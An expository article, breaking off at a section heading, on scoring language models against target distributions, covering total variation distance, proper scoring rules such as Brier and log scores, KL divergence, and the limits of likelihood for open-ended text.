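# Scoring rules for models whose target is a distribution rather than an answer

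## What does it mean for a distribution to be the right answer?

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Developers mostly test such models on questions with an answer key, but some requests have no key because people disagree about the answer, hundreds of different replies would do equally well, or the request is for a random choice. A single reply to such a request is weak evidence about the model, because a good model and a bad one could both have produced it. An evaluator has to collect many replies and compare how often each answer appears with how often it should.

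Weather forecasters have a similar difficulty, because one dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Since at least 1950, statisticians have devised scores that judge a forecaster's stated probabilities over many days. Much of the theory behind scoring language models this way comes from that work.

### Requests without an answer key

Opinion surveys are the clearest examples. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned, and none of these answers is the correct one. Researchers use language models to stand in for the public, for instance to try out a survey before paying for a real one, and a model in that role should give each answer about as often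 as people do. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) built a test of this ability in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*.

Creative requests also have many good answers, but the right proportions are harder to determine. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. For one such request, a metaphor about time, they drew 50 replies from each of 25 models and saw two clusters in a plot, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the two clusters. In both the original replies and a new set, they found one dominant comparison followed by a long tail of rarer ones. On either reading, a reply that compares time to a river is not wrong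 in itself, and the problem shows only when hundreds of replies are compared.

There is no known target for how often a model should compare time to a river, because no one has surveyed which metaphors people use. A user who wants ideas may care only that the model can produce many good ones, not how often it produces each. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covering the valid outputs from matching a target probability for each one.

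When a task asks for draws from a stated random process, the target distribution is exact. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) set up a security agent that must choose one of four servers to inspect. An attacker watches the agent and strikes the server it inspects least, so the agent does best by inspecting each server a quarter of the time, which lets the attacker succeed in 75% of attempts. The prompt told the model to choose each server with equal probability. Although each individual choice was legitimate, over 1,024 separate calls three Gemini models neglected at least one server so badly that the attacker would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

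### The vocabulary, and a question with three answers

An *outcome* is one of the possible answers. A *probability distribution* gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The *target distribution* q gives the share in which each acceptable answer should occur. The *model distribution* p gives the probability that a model produces each answer under a stated prompt and sampling method. The *support* of a distribution is the set of answers whose probability is above zero, and a *sample* is a set of answers drawn from it. The *expected value* of a quantity is its long-run average, which is the sum of each value it can take multiplied by that value's probability.

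Neither p nor q is as well defined as the notation suggests. A model's p changes with the prompt and the settings. When Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from a list that began with "left" and "right", the model favoured "up"; after they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right". In free text, many different replies can also give the same answer. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) handles this with a parser, a small program that extracts the outcome from each reply. The probability of an outcome is then the total probability of all the replies that the parser maps to it.

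The distribution q is usually an estimate from a limited number of people, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Pew's figures have a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. They also describe only one country at one date. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). A model that reproduced the 2021 shares perfectly would miss the 2026 target by a wide margin.

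Take a question with three answers, A, B and C. Of the people who answer it, 70% choose A, 20% choose B and 10% choose C, so q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Suppose for the moment that these shares are exact.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that agree with a reference answer. When there is no answer key, an evaluator might use the answer of a randomly chosen person as the reference. If 70% of people answer A, 20% answer B and 10% answer C, a model that always answers A agrees with the reference 70% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as people do agrees only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54). Accuracy therefore ranks the model that matches the human distribution below one that never gives the answers chosen by 30% of people.

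Two randomly chosen people also agree with each other 54% of the time, so the always-A model agrees with people more often than they agree among themselves. For any target, expected agreement is the sum of p(x) × q(x) over all answers x. This is a weighted average of the human shares, so it can't exceed the largest share. A model therefore gets the best possible score by putting all its probability on the most popular answer, and training a model for agreement trains it to do this.

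This is not a flaw if the task is a bet. Psychologists use the term *probability matching* for choosing options in proportion to how often they pay, and they have generally treated it as a mistake. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one that pays out on 70% of trials and another that pays out on 30%. Always pressing the first wins 70% of the time, while matching the odds wins 58%. The player wants payouts, and the button presses don't need to represent anything.

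Whether the always-A model has made an error thus depends on what its answers are for. Wu and Bodhwani give the hypothetical question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, on which residents divide 50/30/20 between expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and leaving them as they are. One user may want all three positions laid out, in which case the shares hardly matter. Another may ask for an answer that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility, and the model should follow that priority. The 50/30/20 split is the right answer only for someone who wants the model to give each answer as often as residents do.

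Evaluators also use a second kind of accuracy, which checks whether the model's most probable answer is the one that most people gave. On the A/B/C question, the always-A model and the model with the human shares both pass, so this measure doesn't distinguish them. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, shows a similar problem with trained models. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had judged every item. A typical split might be 62/25/13. Models trained on the majority label alone had an accuracy of 0.769, and models trained on the full split had 0.778, a difference well within the noise. But the average squared distance between the models' probabilities and the human shares was a third lower for the models trained on the full split, at 0.079 compared with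 0.118.

### Total variation distance

A more suitable measure compares the two distributions directly. The *total variation distance* takes the gap between p and q at each answer, ignores its sign, adds up the gaps and halves the total:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

For the always-A model, the gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.30. For the model with the human shares, every gap is zero, so the distance is 0. The scale runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. Halving the sum of the gaps avoids counting each error twice, since probability missing from one answer is surplus at another. The result is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the always-A model, 0.2 would have to move from A to B and 0.1 from A to C.

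| Model | A | B | C | Agreement with a random person | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human shares | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Even thirds | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Too much B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The always-A model and the model with too much B are equally far from the target in total variation distance, but the first gives no probability to two of the three answers, while the second includes all three and gets the most popular one wrong. Total variation distance treats a misplaced tenth of probability the same wherever it lies, so an evaluator who thinks dropping a minority answer is worse than overweighting one needs another score as well.

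A model with no information about the question would assign even thirds, which does worst here because the target is lopsided. But on the survey questions of Meister and colleagues, always giving the most popular answer led to an average distance of about 0.71, against 0.36 for spreading the answers evenly. Opinion on those questions was less concentrated than 70/20/10, so a single fixed answer was farther from it.

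A distance of zero guarantees a match only with the population that supplied q. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that gives each group's answers when asked to speak for the other still produces an even split overall. Its distance is 0 from the whole population but 0.6 from each group.

### Stating a distribution and producing answers that follow it

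A model can know a distribution in the sense that it can state it, or in the sense that its answers follow it. To test the first, an evaluator can ask the model what percentage of people would choose A, B and C, and compare the stated percentages with q. To test the second, the evaluator can ask the model the question itself a few hundred times and count the answers. The two abilities are separate, so a model's answers could follow the distribution even if the model couldn't state it.

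Language models often fail to sample from a distribution they can describe. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B. The model stated those percentages correctly when asked to describe the distribution, but answered A in all 200 calls when asked for one answer at a time. Its distance from the target is therefore 0 if the evaluator scores the description and 0.30 if the evaluator scores the samples.

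A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a random number generator outside the model picks one. For 70% of the answers to be A, the model must put a probability of 0.7 on "A" when it answers. To write "70%" in a sentence, it must instead put a high probability on the characters of that number. A model can learn to write "70%" without learning to answer A 70% of the time, and training that rewards a single best answer pushes the probability of "A" towards 1.

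A model can produce many answers in one reply, where it sees what it has already written and can correct for it, or one answer in each of many separate calls, where it cannot. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested both methods in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, using 11 models and 15 standard distributions, with 1,000 draws each time. With all the draws in one reply, the median model passed a statistical test of fit on 7% of the distributions. With separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed on none. Someone who wants to know how the public divides can use the percentages a model states without drawing any samples, but a simulation in which the model plays one respondent per call depends entirely on how well it samples across separate calls.

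### What an evaluator has to work with

An evaluator may have the model's probabilities, only a sample of its answers, or only the percentages it states. The probabilities have no sampling error, but they can mislead when a model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, as many recent models do. Gu and colleagues warn that the reasoning may already determine the choice, so that the probability at the final answer is close to 1 however much the answers vary from call to call. For these models, the sample is the better guide to p.

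On the human side, the evaluator may have the full target shares, as with a fair die, or many human answers, or just one. Kohli notes that most language benchmarks collect three to five judgements per item. On the A/B/C question, three people would all choose A about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the question would then look as if it had a single right answer. The number of people needed depends on the measure. In Kohli's experiments, about ten judgements per item brought most of the possible gain in matching the human shares, but a model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people.

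The scores an evaluator can use depend on the data available from the model and from people. Total variation distance requires each outcome's share in both distributions, which is easy to get for a question with three options but impractical for a task like writing metaphors. If two samples of texts have no text in common, word for word, the distance between them is 1, the maximum, even when the same person wrote both. A single human text is still useful if the evaluator can see the probability the model gave it. An evaluator who has only texts from the model and from people has to compare them by similarity.

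Three questions apply to any score that remains available. The first is whether matching the target distribution q gives a model the best expected score. If it does, the score is called *proper*. Agreement with a random person is not proper, because a model that always answers A scores better than one that follows the human shares. The second is how much data the score needs before it reflects the model more than sampling noise. A model that follows the 70/20/10 shares perfectly will still show an average distance of about 0.14 after ten answers and 0.05 after a hundred, which is why Arabi and colleagues subtract the distance that a perfect sampler would show. The third is how a developer could improve the score without bringing p closer to q. Suppose a model follows the human shares in half of its replies and declines to answer in the rest. Its distance is 0.50 if refusals count as a fourth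 outcome with a target of zero, but 0 if the evaluator discards them before counting.

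## Which scores are best for a model that reports the true distribution?

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a score that weather forecasters could not improve by announcing probabilities they did not believe. John McCarthy stated the general requirement in 1956. Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules*, presents McCarthy's idea as a tournament. A forecaster announces probabilities for an event, then receives a penalty that depends on those probabilities and on whether the event happens. Rational forecasters announce whatever minimises their expected penalty, so an organiser who wants their real beliefs must choose a penalty that makes honesty the best strategy.

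We can treat a language model as the forecaster, its distribution p as the report, and a randomly chosen person's answer as the event.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

A *scoring rule* S(p, y) assigns a loss to the report p when the answer y occurs. If answers follow the target q, the expected loss is

S(p, q) = Σ q(y) S(p, y)

The rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and every q. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Lindgren (2026) writes in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* that a proper score "does not reward cheating". The inequality has to hold for every q because the evaluator usually doesn't know q. The evaluator can still estimate S(p, q), because the average loss over many people's answers approaches it.

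Some rules are proper without being strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of the zero-one rule, which depends only on whether the report's most probable answer occurred. On the A/B/C question, with its target of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), reporting the true distribution gives an expected loss of 0.30 under this rule. Reporting (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) gives the same expected loss, because it also gives A the highest probability.

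All four rules below are strictly proper. The last column gives the loss for the report (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when a person answers B.

| Rule | Loss when answer y occurs | Loss if the answer is B |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln p(y) | 1.61 |
| Brier | Σ (p(x) − 1[x = y])² | 1.14 |
| Spherical | 1 − p(y) / √(Σ p(x)²) | 0.73 |
| Ranked probability | Σ (P(k) − 1[y ≤ k])² | 0.50 |

The bracket 1[...] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The log score uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the *nat*. For questions with two answers, many authors count only one of the two squared errors in the Brier score, which halves it. Hou (2026) uses both versions in *S1CogBench*, a benchmark that tests models on psychology experiments, and warns that the two scores are on different scales.

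The ranked probability score is for answers that have an order, such as Pew's "more concerned", "equally concerned and excited" and "more excited". For each k, it compares P(k), the total probability of the first k answers, with whether the person's answer is among them. Suppose a person answers A, one model splits its probability evenly between A and B, and another splits it evenly between A and C. The log and Brier scores are the same for both models. The ranked probability score is 0.25 for the first and 0.50 for the second, because C is farther from A than B is.

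All four formulas need the model's probabilities. *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner, 2022) treats scoring a model from samples alone as a separate problem.

### Why matching the target minimises the Brier score

Take a single answer x, and let I be 1 if the person gives that answer and 0 if not. The expected value of I is q(x). Adding and subtracting q(x) inside the squared error gives

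(p(x) − I)² = (p(x) − q(x))² + 2(p(x) − q(x))(q(x) − I) + (q(x) − I)²

The middle term is zero on average, because I is equal to q(x) on average. The last term has an expected value of q(x)(1 − q(x)), which is the variance of I. Adding up over all the answers gives the expected Brier score:

S(p, q) = Σ (p(x) − q(x))² + 1 − Σ q(x)²

The model can change only the first part, the squared distance between p and q. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. The rest depends only on the target. For the A/B/C question, the rest is 0.46, which is also the probability that two randomly chosen people disagree.

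The same expansion works for the ranked probability score, with cumulative shares in place of shares. For the spherical score, the proof is geometric. If p and q are treated as vectors, the expected value of p(y) / √(Σ p(x)²) is the length of q times the cosine of the angle between p and q. This is largest when p and q point the same way, which two distributions do only when they are equal.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

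The expected log score is the *cross-entropy* of the target and the model, −Σ q(x) ln p(x). When p = q it becomes the *entropy* of the target, −Σ q(x) ln q(x), which measures how unpredictable the answers are. The difference between the two is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

So the expected log score is also a fixed term plus a divergence. To show that the divergence is never negative, one can use the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p(x)/q(x) and averaging over the target gives

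−KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)) ≤ Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) ≤ 0

where the sums run over the answers in the target's support. Equality requires p(x) = q(x) throughout.

For the A/B/C question, the entropy is 0.80 nats. The even-thirds report has a cross-entropy of 1.10, so its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the target is 0.30. Unlike the squared distance, KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For the report p = (0.7, 0.3, 0), KL(q‖p) is infinite because the model gives zero probability to an answer that 10% of people choose, while KL(p‖q) is 0.12.

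The average log score over a set of answers is minus their average log-likelihood, so fitting a model by maximum likelihood is the same as minimising its log score.

### The linear score

A simpler score, the *linear score*, is the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred. Its expected value is the chance that an answer drawn from the model matches a random person's. This is highest for a model that always gives the most popular answer, so the linear score is improper. Taking the logarithm of the probability before averaging makes the score proper.

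The error can change which forecaster ranks first. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compared hypothetical forecasters who predict how long it will be until an event happens. Three of them have the same information, but only "HighInfoHannah" turns it into correct probabilities. The log score and another strictly proper rule ranked Hannah first, while the linear score ranked "PessimisticPenny" first. The differences were statistically significant, so too little data doesn't explain them.

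### Every proper rule comes from a dome

Brier's and McCarthy's rules are members of an infinite family. McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971 described the family for a finite list of answers, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous and more general version. For losses, their theorem states that a rule is proper exactly when

S(p, y) = H(p) + h(y) − Σ h(x) p(x)

where H is a concave function and h is its slope at p. (The theorem leaves out some rules with badly behaved infinite values. Gneiting and Raftery use rewards instead of losses, so their function is convex.) H(p) is the loss that a perfect model expects when the target is p.

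When there are only two answers, yes and no, the theorem can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the share of yes, from 0 to 1, and H is a dome-shaped curve above it. For a model that reports p, a straight line joins its loss if the answer is no, plotted at the left edge, to its loss if the answer is yes, plotted at the right edge. The line's height at any point q is the model's expected loss when the target is q, because expected loss is the average of the two losses weighted by the shares of no and yes. The rule is proper if each such line touches the curve at its own p and never passes below it. A model that reports q then has the lowest possible expected loss when the target is q, because its line touches the curve there.

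If the dome is curved everywhere, each line touches it at only one point and the rule is strictly proper. The zero-one rule instead has two straight slopes that meet at one half. All reports on the same side of one half share a line, so the rule can't distinguish them. The Brier and log scores both have smooth domes, but the log score's dome is vertical at its edges. The line for a reported probability of 0 for yes is therefore vertical, and the model's loss is infinite if anyone answers yes.

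The gap between the line for p and the dome, measured above q, is a *Bregman divergence*. It is the squared distance for the Brier score and the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the log score. According to Ziegel, these divergences appeared in McCarthy's work about ten years before Lev Bregman introduced them in 1967.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only f-divergence that comes from a proper scoring rule. Total variation distance is also an f-divergence, so it doesn't come from one, and an evaluator can't find a loss for single answers whose average is the total variation distance plus a constant.

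### Locality

A scoring rule is *local* if the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred. The log score is local, but the Brier score also depends on how the model spread probability over the other answers. Suppose two models each give A a probability of 0.7, and one puts the remaining 0.3 on B while the other splits it equally between B and C. If a person answers A, both models get a log score of 0.36, but the first gets a Brier score of 0.18 and the second gets 0.14.

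With two answers, every rule is local, since the probability of one answer fixes the probability of the other. With three or more, the log score is essentially the only strictly proper local rule. The argument is short if the loss is a smooth function s of p(y). When the report equals the target, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another must not lower the expected loss. This requires q(x) s′(q(x)) to be the same for every answer x, where s′ is the slope of s. With at least three answers, the probabilities of any two can vary independently, because the others can make up the rest of the total. So t s′(t) must be constant for t between 0 and 1, which means s(t) = −a ln t + b. The constants a and b change the score's scale and starting point, but not which report is best.

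Statisticians disagree about whether scores should be local. Gneiting and Raftery report José Bernardo's argument that only the probability a scientist gave to the true value should count, but they call this debatable because atmospheric scientists want to give credit for near misses. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the ranked probability score and suggests testing whether sensitivity to distance is useful in practice. If it is, distinguishing a perfect forecaster from an imperfect one should take fewer matches with a score that has it.

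For survey answers, the choice depends on whether their order is meaningful. Mistaking "more concerned" for "equally concerned and excited" is plausibly a smaller error than mistaking it for "more excited", but metaphors for time have no such order. Locality is also practical because an evaluator can compute the log score of a long text without listing every other text the model might have written.

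### Proper rules disagree about imperfect models

The true distribution has the lowest expected loss under every strictly proper rule, but these rules can rank other reports differently. The table gives expected losses when the target is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). For the ranked probability score, the answers are ordered A, B, C.

| Report | Brier | Log (nats) | Spherical | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
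| True distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| C missing (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.48 | infinite | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Always A (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Too much B (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Even thirds | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The report that leaves out C is almost perfect by the Brier score and even thirds is the worst of the five, but even thirds is much better than the report without C by the log score. Proper rules also differ on the always-A report and the one with too much B, which have the same total variation distance from the target. Always-A is better by the Brier and spherical scores, and too much B is better by the log and ranked probability scores.

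The rules also rank smaller errors differently. If 70% of people answer yes, a model that reports 60% and one that reports 80% are equally far off and get the same Brier score. The log score is better for the 60% report, and the spherical score is better for the 80% report. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) found more generally that the log score is better for errors towards more uncertainty and the spherical score is better for errors towards less.

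Part of the explanation is that each score represents a different mix of decisions. Suppose someone will act if the probability of yes is above a threshold, which depends on the losses from acting wrongly and from failing to act. Any proper score for a yes/no question is a weighted mixture of the losses from such decisions. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)). In the log score, a threshold of 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 50%, so the log score is far more sensitive than the Brier score to the difference between a forecast of 0.1% and one of 2%.

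As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite number of observations. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) concludes that when no forecaster is perfect, an evaluator needs some further measure of quality to decide between them. Usually none of the language models being compared is perfect, so properness alone is a weak reason to trust a ranking. Evaluators have a reason to use the log score if they care most about a model missing minority answers, and the Brier score if they care about the size of errors in the shares and regard a missing 1% as a small error.

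### Infinite scores and the constants that remove them

If a model reports a probability of zero for even one answer that someone gives, its average log score is infinite, however well it did on the rest. Sometimes the zero comes only from rounding. Hou tested a model called Jev whose interface rounds probabilities to two decimals, and its log score was infinite on five of the nine tasks that involved predicting human responses. Another model, Laya, rounded to four decimals, and its score on one task was infinite because it gave zero to 192 of 108,248 human responses. Hou calculated that without rounding the score would have been at least about 2.48, still worse than the 2.04 for a uniform guess.

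Evaluators often avoid this problem by raising any probability below a small floor to the floor itself, but the choice of floor can decide the ranking. With a floor of 0.01, the report (0.7, 0.3, 0) has an expected log score of 0.95 and beats a report of even thirds, which scores 1.10. With a floor of one in a million, it scores 1.87 and loses. Neither floor is more correct, so a published log score means little unless the floor is published with it.

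A floor also makes the score improper for rare answers. If 2% of people give some answer and the floor is 0.01, a model scores better by reporting zero for it, because the evaluator counts the zero as 1% and the model can spread the spare 2% over the other answers. Mixing the model's distribution with a little of the uniform distribution distorts the score less, and the probabilities still add up to 1. With a 1% mixture, the best report for C on the A/B/C question is 9.8% instead of 10%. If the evaluator treats the mixture as the model under test, the log score remains proper, but it measures the mixture and not the original model.

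### Reading a score against the target's own entropy

The best possible log score is 0.80 on the A/B/C question and 0 on a question where everyone gives the same answer. A model that correctly reports a 50/50 split gets 0.69, while a model that gives only 60% to an answer on which everyone agrees gets 0.51, a lower loss even though its prediction is wrong. Without the target's entropy, a reader can't tell how much of a log score comes from the model's error. The Brier score has the same problem, with 1 − Σ q(x)² in place of the entropy.

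When two models answer the same questions, the fixed term cancels out of the difference between their scores. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because some sets are harder to predict. One remedy is to report reference points beside the score, such as the scores of a uniform guess and of a psychological model fitted to human data. In Hou's results for a task with two options, the best open model scored 0.41, nearly matching the fitted model's 0.40, while a uniform guess scored 0.69. On a task with four options, the best open model scored 1.34, barely better than the 1.39 of a uniform guess, while the fitted model scored 0.84.

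Meteorologists combine such reference points into a *skill score*, which is 0 for a reference forecast and 1 for an ideal one. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, though for the Brier score the advantage from misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

Another remedy is to measure the distance between the model's probabilities and the shares of human annotators who chose each answer, so that a perfect match scores zero. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition in predicting how annotators divide, used cross-entropy as its main measure. Its successor, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), replaced cross-entropy with the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance, after earlier work found that cross-entropy had counterintuitive properties. For ordered answers, it used the Wasserstein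 distance, which also counts how far probability has to move.

The Manhattan distance is easier to read but is improper when there are few annotators. With one annotator it equals 2(1 − p(y)), which is the linear score. One of the 2023 datasets had five judgements per tweet. If 10% of people would label a tweet offensive, all five annotators will label it not offensive 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the report with the lowest expected Manhattan distance is 0% rather than the true 10%.

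Squared distance avoids this. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses a "soft Brier score", the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares. With n independent annotators, its expected value is

Σ (p(x) − q(x))² + (1 − Σ q(x)²) / n

With one annotator, this is the ordinary Brier score. The true distribution is the best report however many annotators there are, and the term that the model can't change shrinks as their number grows. On the A/B/C question, that term falls from 0.46 with one annotator to 0.09 with five and 0.005 with a hundred.

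## What does likelihood show about open-ended text?

Nobody can list every text that might answer an open-ended request, but a language model gives each one a probability. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can compute a log score from just one human-written text. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that text.

### From token probabilities to bits per byte

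Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, put typical vocabularies at 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

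p(text) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of "umbrella", which a model might write as two tokens, "um" and "brella". If "um" has a probability of 0.02 and "brella" then has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the word is their product, 0.018. The last token of a reply is a marker that ends it. If the marker were left out, the product would be the total probability of all replies that begin with the same words.

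The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log loss of a text is the sum of the losses of its tokens. Researchers usually report an average. *Perplexity* is e raised to the average loss per token, in nats. A perplexity of 20 means that the average loss is the same as if the model had given each token in the text a probability of 1/20. *Bits per byte* is the total loss in bits (nats divided by 0.693) divided by the text's size in bytes. A compression program built on the model could shrink the text to roughly that total number of bits, as *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes.

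Models differ in their *tokenisers*, the programs that cut text into tokens, so their averages per token aren't comparable. Two models can give the same 180-byte text exactly the same probability but have different averages per token because one cuts it into 40 tokens and the other into 50.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 | 50 |
| Total loss (nats) | 120 | 120 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 3.0 | 2.4 |
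| Perplexity | 20.1 | 11.0 |
| Bits per byte | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The second model's perplexity is almost half the first's, though neither predicts the text better. Total loss and bits per byte don't have this problem, because the number of bytes is the same for every model. (They are still slightly too high for both, because most tokenisers could cut the same text in several ways and evaluators count only one of them.)

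Averaging can also make the score improper. Dividing the total loss over all texts by the total number of tokens is harmless when the models share a tokeniser. But some evaluators average the loss within each text and then average the results, which gives each token of a short text more weight. If half of people give one 5-token answer to a question and half give one 20-token answer, a model gets the best expected score by giving the short answer a probability of 80%.

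### One human text per prompt

For most open-ended prompts, an evaluator has a single human reply. One reply per prompt is enough to estimate a model's average score under a proper scoring rule, because the loss on a randomly chosen reply is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected loss on that prompt. The errors largely cancel out over many prompts. If an evaluator can collect 1,000 human texts, one text for each of 1,000 prompts gives a more precise average than ten texts for each of 100, because prompts also differ in difficulty.

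The average loss doesn't show how well the model did on any particular prompt, or how far its loss is from the best possible. The best possible average loss is the target's entropy, which the evaluator can't estimate from the share of people who gave each answer, because almost everyone writes something different in free text. The texts must also be new to the models, because a model that had memorised them would get a low loss without matching the distribution they came from.

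### A model that is 99% noise

Theis and colleagues show that a model can have an excellent log loss and still produce almost nothing but rubbish. Their argument, which they credit to earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre, starts from a good model p and a bad one that produces random noise. A third model uses the good one 1% of the time and the noise 99% of the time:

m(text) = 0.01 × p(text) + 0.99 × noise(text)

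The second term can't be negative, so m(text) is at least a hundredth of p(text). The mixture's loss on any text is therefore at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats higher than the good model's. This limit stays the same however long the text is, while the total loss grows with length. In tests by Sorensen and colleagues, a version of Google's Gemma model had a loss of 164 nats on opinions written by UK residents. A mixture of 1% that model and 99% noise would have a loss less than 3% higher.

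The loss stays low because the evaluator always feeds the mixture human text. Suppose the good model has a loss of 3 nats per token on this text, while the noise, which is uniform over 32,000 tokens, has a loss of 10.4. Before the first token, the odds are 99 to 1 that the text is noise. After one human-written token, they are about 16 to 1 that it came from the good model, and after two they are over 20,000 to 1. From then on, the mixture predicts almost exactly as the good model does. When the mixture generates its own text, it produces noise 99% of the time because there are no human-written tokens to shift the odds toward the good model.

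The log score is still proper. The good model has a lower loss than the mixture, and comparing the two on the same texts would show a gap of 4.6 nats. But a third model that produced only sensible text would rank below the mixture if its loss on human text were 5 nats higher than the good model's.

Theis and colleagues also consider the case where the 99% consists of memorised training examples. Nearly all the samples then look perfect, and the loss is again at most 4.61 nats higher than the good model's. A model that only repeats memorised examples also produces convincing samples, but its loss on new data is very poor. They conclude that log-likelihood and sample quality are largely independent for high-dimensional data such as images and long texts.

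### Wordings and views

Someone who wants to know whether a model matches the range of human opinion faces a similar problem. As Jo notes, "umbrella", "Umbrella" and "parasol" are different strings with much the same meaning, and a view on a political question can have millions of wordings. If each text expresses exactly one view, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human texts and the model's splits into two parts:

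KL(texts) = KL(views) + average KL(wordings within a view)

The first part compares the shares of the views, and the second compares how people and the model word each view. Suppose people answer the A/B/C question in a 100-token paragraph instead of ticking a box, and their views still split 70/20/10. A model that argues for A 98% of the time and for B and C 1% each has almost eliminated the minority views, which lowers its average log-likelihood by 0.59 nats per text. A second model that matches the shares exactly but predicts wording 0.01 nats per token worse loses 1 nat per text, so it ranks below the first model.

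*On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) credits Theis and colleagues with the general point that a model can get the proportions of a distribution's main clusters completely wrong and still have a high likelihood. To score only the views, the evaluator first has to sort the texts by view.

### The distribution that users meet

Evaluators usually compute likelihood from the model's unmodified probabilities, but users often receive text generated with settings that change them. The most common is *temperature*, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a model with the human shares of 70/20/10 answers A 91% of the time, B 7% and C 2%. Another setting, *nucleus sampling*, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. With a total of 0.9, the same model never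 answers C, so its log loss is infinite if any person does. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), users typically adjust temperature by trial and error to make text seem more or less varied. A published likelihood therefore describes the text users see only if they use the evaluator's settings.

For many commercial models, an outsider can't compute the likelihood of a human text, because the service returns only the model's own text or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Sorensen and colleagues add that companies often restrict access to the pretrained versions of their models, so outsiders can't measure how later training changed them.

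### Pretrained and instruction-tuned models on Spectrum Suite

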